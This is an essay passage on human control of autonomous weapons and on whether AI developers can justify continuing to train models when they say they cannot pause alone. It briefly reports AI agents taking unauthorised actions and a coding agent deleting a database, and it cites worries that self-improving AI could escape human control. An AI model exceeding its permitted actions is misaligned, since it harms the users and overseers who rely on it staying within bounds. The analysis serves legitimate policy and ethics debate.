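The second premise was false of Patriot in 2003. People could have narrowed the classification criteria, loaded the missing codes and taught crews about false alarms. So the argument doesn't show that the Army should not have deployed Patriot. It better supports the claim that a battery without its codes and communications should not have been allowed to fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile.

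### The case for a ban

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted people to control each attack. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that control over a whole operation is not enough, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee control over individual attacks.

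Someone who judges each target can account for things nobody foresaw, such as a school bus broken down beside a tank. Software errors can also recur more widely than one soldier's misjudgement. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the Iraq war. If they all used the same broad criteria, a jet that descended in the wrong way was in danger near any unit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, has proposed a narrower ban. In 2021 it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others only with human supervision and limits on their targets, area, duration and scale. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should include (ICRC, 2026). Its president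 took the issue to the UN Security Council on 24 November. Spoljaric insisted that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

### The case for limits set in advance

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. He thinks people can exercise enough control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act. Borrowing a distinction from Sean Welsh, he says people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules for a weapon, but not always in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

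His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, upload a list of markings that identify what it must not strike, and set it to switch off after an hour. The hardware also limits what it can attack, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't hit a city fifty miles away.

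Wood compares such weapons to artillery shells and mines, which nobody supervises on the way to their targets either. The comparison is better for short missions than for long ones. Suppose civilian trucks enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. If a shell takes one minute to land, the chance that a truck arrives in the meantime is about 0.17 per cent. If an autonomous weapon searches the area for six hours, the chance is

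1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 45 per cent.

This supports Wood's demand for time limits, but it also means that the fact that nobody supervises a shell is a poor defence of a weapon that searches for targets for hours.

The Tornado case partly supports Wood. The British board thought that the computer's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, so a rule set in advance might have saved the aircraft when the person in the firing loop did not. But the case also suggests that good faith, which Wood assumes throughout of the people who develop and deploy these weapons, is not enough. Nothing in the British report suggests that the Army acted in bad faith when it sent Patriot to Iraq with criteria written for worldwide use. A duty to set limits therefore also requires someone to check that the limits suit the place where the weapon will be used.

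Wood thinks that some weapons should never be deployed even if they are under human control, such as those that continue to learn in the field. He also thinks that unpredictable weapons may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants as the law requires. On his account, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is grossly negligent. Control in this sense therefore requires much less than the ability to prevent grave errors.

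### When waiting costs lives

An opponent of the first premise can point out that a weapon that sometimes makes grave errors may still save more lives than a slower one. Suppose an automatic missile defence stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles but shoots down one friendly aircraft with two people on board. If the same system waits for a person to approve each shot, it stops 70 per cent and shoots down no friendly aircraft. Each missile that gets through kills five people. If the enemy fires n missiles, the expected deaths are

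automatic: 0.1 × 5n + 2 = 0.5n + 2,

with approval: 0.3 × 5n = 1.5n.

The two death tolls are equal when n, the number of missiles, is 2. With nine missiles, as in Iraq, the automatic system results in 6.5 deaths and the slower one in 13.5. With a single missile, the slower system does better, with 1.5 deaths to 2.5. In a heavy attack, a rule that always requires human approval would therefore lead to more deaths than one that always allows automatic fire, but in a quiet week with many friendly flights it would lead to fewer.

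The example favours human judgement by assuming that people shoot down no friendly aircraft. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributes this to Kuwaiti air defences. But New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) noted at the time that most people suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If the jet was responsible, having a pilot at the controls did not prevent the mistake.

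It matters who causes the deaths as well as how many there are. When a battery hits an ally or an airliner, the defenders have killed people themselves, rather than failed to stop the enemy from killing them. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, and would accept some extra deaths from enemy missiles to avoid killing bystanders. *Machine Failing* also discusses the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, none of whom had any part in the fighting. But it would be hard to justify letting hundreds die to remove a tiny risk to one aircraft.

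The comparison also has to include options between deploying Patriot as it was and not deploying it at all. The Army could have allowed fast, automatic engagement of ballistic missiles but required extra checks before a battery fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. The extra checks would have put the battery's own crew at greater risk, but they might have saved the Tornado without weakening the defence against the nine ballistic missiles.

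### What "able to oversee" has to mean

Supporters of a ban need a definition of oversight that the Patriot crews did not meet. If control over individual attacks means only that a person decides whether to launch, both shootdowns were under human control. The definition must therefore require that the person has enough time and information to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. Many defences now in use would also fail this test. Wood calls the demand for control over individual attacks a "ban in disguise", and objects that it would rule out anti-missile systems and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, which often work without a person in or on the loop.

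A treaty could exempt weapons that shoot only at incoming munitions. That would remove much of the objection, but the exemption's safety would depend on how well the weapons recognise munitions, and the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado believed they were shooting at a missile.

For Wood, being able to oversee a weapon means knowing it well enough to foresee what it might hit, and being able to set limits that make the possible results acceptable. Those who set Patriot's criteria probably had this ability and used it badly. Wood therefore needs a standard for how narrow the limits must be, and that standard has to vary with where the weapon is used. An anti-tank weapon may need few limits in an empty desert, but near a town, any limits strict enough to keep civilians safe may make it useless.

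Wood is also right that a person in the loop can be worse than useless. He distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which users surrender it. A commander who plans an attack and sends an autonomous weapon to carry it out may have thought hard about who could be in the area, while an analyst who approves whatever targets a computer recommends may not have thought at all, even though every strike needs the analyst's approval. A crew that has learned to trust the symbol on its screen risks becoming like the analyst.

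The first premise is more plausible if it allows for both kinds of control and for the alternatives. Deployment would then be permissible only if someone can, before or during use, keep the risk of grave errors low enough to be justified by the harm that the weapon prevents. A defence against a heavy missile attack could meet this condition even if nobody can review each shot, while a weapon that roams a city for hours probably could not. Someone still has to know the risk, so a government that has never measured how often its weapon misidentifies targets ought not to deploy it until it can say that the risk is low enough.

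### Feasible precautions

The law of war already imposes a duty of this kind. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. "Attack" covers defensive as well as offensive violence against an enemy. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it accepts many of the same rules. These rules protect civilians, so they were not written for cases like the Tornado.

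"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty is therefore an obligation of means, and lawyers often call the care it demands due diligence. If a commander checks the available intelligence and still hits a civilian house because of an error nobody could have noticed, the commander has not breached the duty.

The Protocol requires "feasible" precautions in the choice of weapon and method, so a commander can't excuse harm just by showing that a weapon was uncontrollable after launch. Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon to search farmland at midday, and it destroys a bulldozer and kills the driver. If nobody could have called the weapon back, there was no duty to call it back once it was on its way. But the commander could have waited until night, used a different weapon or cancelled the attack. Like Adams, who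 could not reach Brown because he had gone to the cinema, the commander became unable to prevent the harm by doing something avoidable.

The defence is stronger if the army had no better weapon. What is feasible depends on an army's resources, and lawyers generally don't read the Protocol as requiring a poor army to buy precision missiles. But the Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit as the Protocol requires. This prohibition has no exception for attackers who lack a better weapon. It doesn't require the impossible, because an army can comply by not attacking with that weapon.

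Enemy jamming can also break the link to a weapon that its users could otherwise have recalled. The users are not at fault for the jamming, but it is common enough in war that careful users plan for it, for example by setting the weapon to switch itself off when it loses contact. The Protocol also requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A government that skips this review is much like Smith's doctor, who did not read the journal that would have warned him.

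### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules.

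The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

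Part of the disagreement is about what human control means. Wood describes how the UN's expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A 2025 draft would require the effects of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using them. This wording could allow control through limits set in advance, because a commander can predict a weapon's effects without watching it. But "adequately" doesn't specify how often a weapon may be wrong, which is what a commander would most need to know.

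States have not agreed on a treaty, but their existing duties still apply. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I must take feasible precautions and refrain from indiscriminate attacks, whatever the conference decides in 2028. A treaty could add clearer limits, such as a maximum time a weapon may search without supervision, and make violations easier to identify.

### Weapons and civilian systems

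Airbags are a counterexample to the first premise if it means that deploying a system whose grave errors nobody can prevent is always wrong. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene, and it occasionally kills someone. Carmakers fit airbags because they save far more people than they harm, and because engineers can test them thoroughly beforehand. The more plausible version of the premise takes into account the harm that a system prevents, and airbags are permissible under that version.

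Many AI agents don't have to act as quickly as a missile defence system, which may have to fire within a minute. PocketOS would have lost very little if its coding agent had waited an hour for permission to delete anything. An agent could also wait for permission before rejecting a job application or forwarding an unpublished manuscript, with little loss. Unless delay would do serious harm, a deployer can't justify leaving people out of the decision by comparing its agent to a missile defence system. A company that can neither make an agent wait nor limit the damage it can do ought not to connect it to a live database.

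Wood suggests that ways of controlling autonomous weapons may, with some changes, also be acceptable in fields such as medicine and transport, which are no riskier than war. But these fields have different standards for acceptable harm. The law of war permits an attack that is expected to kill civilians if their deaths would not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, whereas a hospital has no comparable permission to sacrifice patients for its own advantage. A level of control that is lawful in war may therefore be far too low for a hospital.

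A stricter standard is also usually easier for civilian deployers to meet, because they have more time and no enemy is trying to deceive the system. A hospital that doubts whether its physicians can catch a diagnostic AI's mistakes can run the AI for six months without acting on its output, and compare its answers with later test results before any patient's treatment depends on the AI.

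## AI developers who say they cannot pause alone

A company that delays training a powerful AI model may protect nobody if its rivals train one anyway. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. By contrast, a hospital that waits six months before relying on a diagnostic AI protects its own patients, whatever other hospitals do.

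### What Anthropic promised before and after

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability.

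Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it has reduced the risk at least as much as they have.

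In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also thought that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

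Only the last of these reasons is about inability, and the old promise already covered that case. A company that can't protect a model from a foreign intelligence service can still decide not to train it, as Anthropic had promised. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic also needed to argue that pausing alone would be useless or harmful.

### The argument for racing and the argument against

Anthropic also argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable,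 because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He also believes that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by starting a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, and has quietly weakened its pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

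The statement is three sentences long and leaves most of its argument unstated. At its strongest, the argument is that a company that thinks its product could escape human control can't justify building it just by pointing out that others would. Each company that races also gives the others a reason to race. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had already described this as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

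Anthropic's record supports the critics here. The company takes credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If its example influenced them, its retreat may influence them too. Anthropic could reply that its rivals copied safeguards that required little sacrifice, and that they would not copy a pause that made them lose their position. That may be true, but then a race to the top can't be expected to produce the safeguards that require the most sacrifice.

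### What other developers say and do

Most leading developers now want someone to be able to slow the whole industry. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. Two weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed an international body that could slow the industry if necessary. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected that centralised regulation was more dangerous, although his chief scientist had signed *Pacing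 the Frontier*.

In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It did not require the companies to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

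Two of these developers have paused work alone. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work in August after concluding that it could pose critical cybersecurity risks, and that Anthropic then paused some training and testing because its agents had taken unauthorised actions. In November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

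A developer can pause alone for weeks. The dispute is about pauses long enough for a company to lose its place among the leaders. "Cannot" is misleading there too, because Anthropic is able to stop but thinks that would be a mistake. Amodei writes that the company "would stop" if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

### Three developers and one disaster

If "ought" implies "can", an overseer who can't stop a system in time has no duty to stop it. A developer could likewise argue that it can't prevent a disaster that its rivals would cause anyway, and so has no duty to. But every developer can make this argument, and if it works for all of them, none of them has a duty to prevent a disaster that they could prevent together.

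Suppose that three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are about to train models that nobody yet knows how to control. Any one of these models would cause a disaster. If all three companies pause for a year, researchers will have time to find a way to control the models.

| Birch and Cedar | If Ash trains | If Ash pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | Disaster | No disaster |
| Only one pauses | Disaster | Disaster |
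| Neither pauses | Disaster | Disaster |

Ash can prevent the disaster only if Birch and Cedar pause too. If Ash expects them to go ahead, it will conclude that its own pause would achieve nothing, and it may go ahead as well. Birch and Cedar can reason the same way. If all three act on their predictions about each other, they make those predictions come true.

Ash may therefore be right that it can't prevent the disaster, but it can stop contributing to it by cancelling its own training run. It may lose investors, staff and perhaps its independence if it cancels, but those losses don't make it unable to cancel. An employee can make the same choice on a smaller scale. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning because he thought the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. He could not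 stop either company by resigning, but he did end his own contribution to the race.

It is harder to say whether Ash has a duty to withdraw if withdrawing makes no difference. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher who signed the November statement, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a harm they take part in even if their own part changes nothing. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which almost no crew on its own affected how much of the city burned. But the bomber crews intended to act together, while Ash would be glad if Birch and Cedar went out of business. Kutz's argument therefore applies better to the employees of one company than to three rivals.

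### Duties for a group that has not formed

Philosophers first discussed this kind of problem using emergencies among strangers. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagined subway passengers who watch one person attack another. No passenger could safely restrain the attacker alone, but several of them together could. Held thought that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act when the right action would be obvious to any reasonable person. When it is less obvious, they may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that can decide what to do.

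Developers are more often in the second situation. It isn't obvious how long they should pause, which kinds of training the pause should cover, or what to do about Chinese competitors. By Held's standard, Ash, Birch and Cedar could reasonably disagree about all of this and still be to blame if they never tried to settle it.

Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) that a group can have duties only if it has a way of making decisions. Until such a group exists, each person who could help form one may have a duty to take steps towards forming it. Ash can't make Birch and Cedar pause, but it can invite them to talks, propose a rule for deciding when a pause should end, and respond constructively to their proposals. Ash can do all of this alone, so these duties fit the principle that "ought" implies "can". Their weakness is that a company could attend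 meetings for a year while still training its model. Ash could also fulfil these duties and fail because Cedar refuses to talk. Ash would then have breached no duty, even though the disaster happens.

In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that several agents can hold a duty jointly, without forming a new agent, when they are jointly able to do something and each has good reason to think about what "we" can do. For example, two passers-by who could together lift a fallen tree off someone can have a joint duty to do so without first forming an organization. On this view, Ash, Birch and Cedar can already have a joint duty to pause. Ash's share is to do its part and help make sure the others do theirs, and it can't excuse itself by considering only what it could achieve alone.

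Holly Lawford-Smith, who helped to develop the distinction between hard and soft constraints, argues in *What 'We'?* (2015) that it is a mistake to assign obligations to uncoordinated groups, particularly because it leaves individuals wondering what morality requires of them. "The AI industry must slow down" has this fault, because Ash's directors cannot tell from it whether to cancel the training run that starts on Monday.

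### An obligation without an owner

It may also be that all three companies ought to pause even though no company or group has a duty to bring this about. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, argues that some things are obligatory without being obligatory for anyone. If you and I have each promised to vote, morality requires that we both vote. But each of us has a duty only to cast our own vote, so neither of us has a duty to ensure that we both do.

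He also imagines a fire code that requires every building to have an emergency exit, written by legislators who couldn't agree whether owners or builders should provide it. A building without an exit violates the code, but the code gives nobody the duty to install one.

Vranas, who defends "ought implies can" for the duties of particular agents, thinks it fails for obligations of this kind. Suppose each runner in a race has promised to finish first and is able to. It is then obligatory that they all finish first, in a tie, even if they have no way to coordinate one. Vranas instead proposes a weaker condition, that what is obligatory must still be both possible and avoidable given everything that has happened so far. A joint pause meets this condition until the first of the three companies finishes its model.

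However, the voters and runners already have individual duties because they made promises. Ash, Birch and Cedar have promised nothing, so Vranas's examples don't establish that a joint pause is obligatory. Such an obligation would need another basis, such as the public's claim to protection from a disaster it never agreed to risk. If it has one, it resembles the unfinished fire code, and the natural remedy is for a legislature to decide who must do what.

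### What Ash can do before the others agree

Ash can begin by signing a conditional promise, such as "We will pause on 1 March if the other two have signed this same promise by then." If all three companies sign by that date, all three must pause that day. If Cedar never signs, Ash and Birch have lost nothing by signing. If each company instead promised to pause once the other two had paused, all three could keep their promises and go on training, because none would have to go first.

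Anthropic's promise to match its competitors resembles the first kind. It takes effect only when every competitor with a highly capable model already has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all the leading developers made the same promise and none had such an argument, none would have to delay. Anthropic's promise about being in the lead is better in this respect because it doesn't depend on other developers acting first, but it lapses when a rival catches up.

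Ash can also let outsiders check what it does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's and report whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic adopted this measure without waiting for its rivals. Verification makes a conditional promise more credible, and it may do more than a gesture of restraint to persuade other companies to pause. Suppose Ash thinks that Birch and Cedar each have a 30 per cent chance of joining a pause, independently of each other. The chance that both join is 0.3², or 9 per cent. If a verifiable promise raises each chance to 70 per cent, the chance that both join rises to 49 per cent.

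Third, Ash can press for a law, which could bind Cedar even if Cedar never signs. A law could also remove an obstacle for willing companies, since rivals that agree to limit their output may breach competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In his November essay, he proposes legislation with independent testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Legislators therefore have good reason to take advice from people other than Anthropic, though this is no reason for Anthropic to stop asking for a law.

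### If Cedar breaks the agreement

Suppose that all three companies pause, and Cedar secretly resumes. Cedar had the clearest duty of the three and can't claim that it was powerless, because the other two had paused and it could have prevented the disaster on its own by staying paused.

Ash and Birch's remaining options depend on when they find out about Cedar's training run. If the run takes 100 days and inspectors who visit every 30 days can recognise it, Ash and Birch have at least 70 days left to alert the government or seek a court order. If the inspectors come every 180 days, Cedar can start the day after a visit and finish more than two months before the next one. The agreement then gives Ash and Birch no power to prevent the disaster, even though all three companies signed it in public.

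If Ash and Birch promised to pause on the condition that Cedar complied, their promises lapse once they learn of Cedar's breach. Other duties replace those promises, such as the duty to report Cedar while someone can still stop it. Ash and Birch don't automatically gain permission to resume training, because that depends on whether their own models would add to the danger, which the promises never settled.

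### No procedure, no duty

Collins and Lawford-Smith would object that Ash, Birch and Cedar can't have the joint duty Schwenkenbecher describes, because they have no common procedure for making decisions and so aren't an agent that can have a duty. Vranas considers a similar objection about pedestrians who witness a mugging. He replies that if the pedestrians can stop it together, they are already an agent in the sense that matters, and if they can't, they have no duty to stop it.

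This reply depends on whether the group can act, and three companies are usually better placed to act together than strangers in the street. Each has a board, lawyers and a budget, and has months rather than seconds to contact the other two. The White House accord shows that rival AI companies can sign a common document when a government brings them together, but not that they could agree to pause, which would cost them far more than an audit.

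Even if the objection succeeds and the three companies together have no duty to pause, Ash still has its own duty to take steps towards an agreement. Collins, who accepts that groups need a procedure, proposed such duties for this situation. The companies would then have to remedy their lack of a procedure.

### When a lone pause makes things worse

In the three-company example, a lone pause achieves nothing. Real risks are more likely to add up. Suppose each of the three companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

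1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent.

If Ash pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Pausing alone removes almost a third of the danger, though it does not make the world safe.

Anthropic argues that the others would not carry on as before. They might hire Ash's researchers, win its customers and take more risks with less competition from a careful rival. For Ash's pause to make a disaster more likely overall, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise above about 14.6 per cent, since 1 − 0.854² is again about 27.1 per cent. Each rival would have to become nearly 50 per cent more dangerous because Ash had stopped. That could happen after a two-year pause, but it seems unlikely after a six-week one.

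The comparison changes if Ash is much safer than its rivals. If its own risk is 2 per cent and theirs is 12 per cent each, the total is about 24.1 per cent with all three and 22.6 per cent after Ash pauses. Each rival's risk then has to rise only to about 12.9 per cent for the pause to backfire. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much more careful than the rest. All three companies may believe they are the most careful, but at least two of them would be wrong. A company that really is much more careful should be able to show outside evaluators why its own risk is lower.

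Nobody has measured how much more dangerous rivals become when one developer stops, and the pauses of 2026 were too short and too recent to show it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a six-week delay. This is at least weak evidence that a short pause need not frighten investors away, though a longer one might. A company that fears this can slow down in stages, watch whether its rivals slow down or speed up, and publish what it finds.
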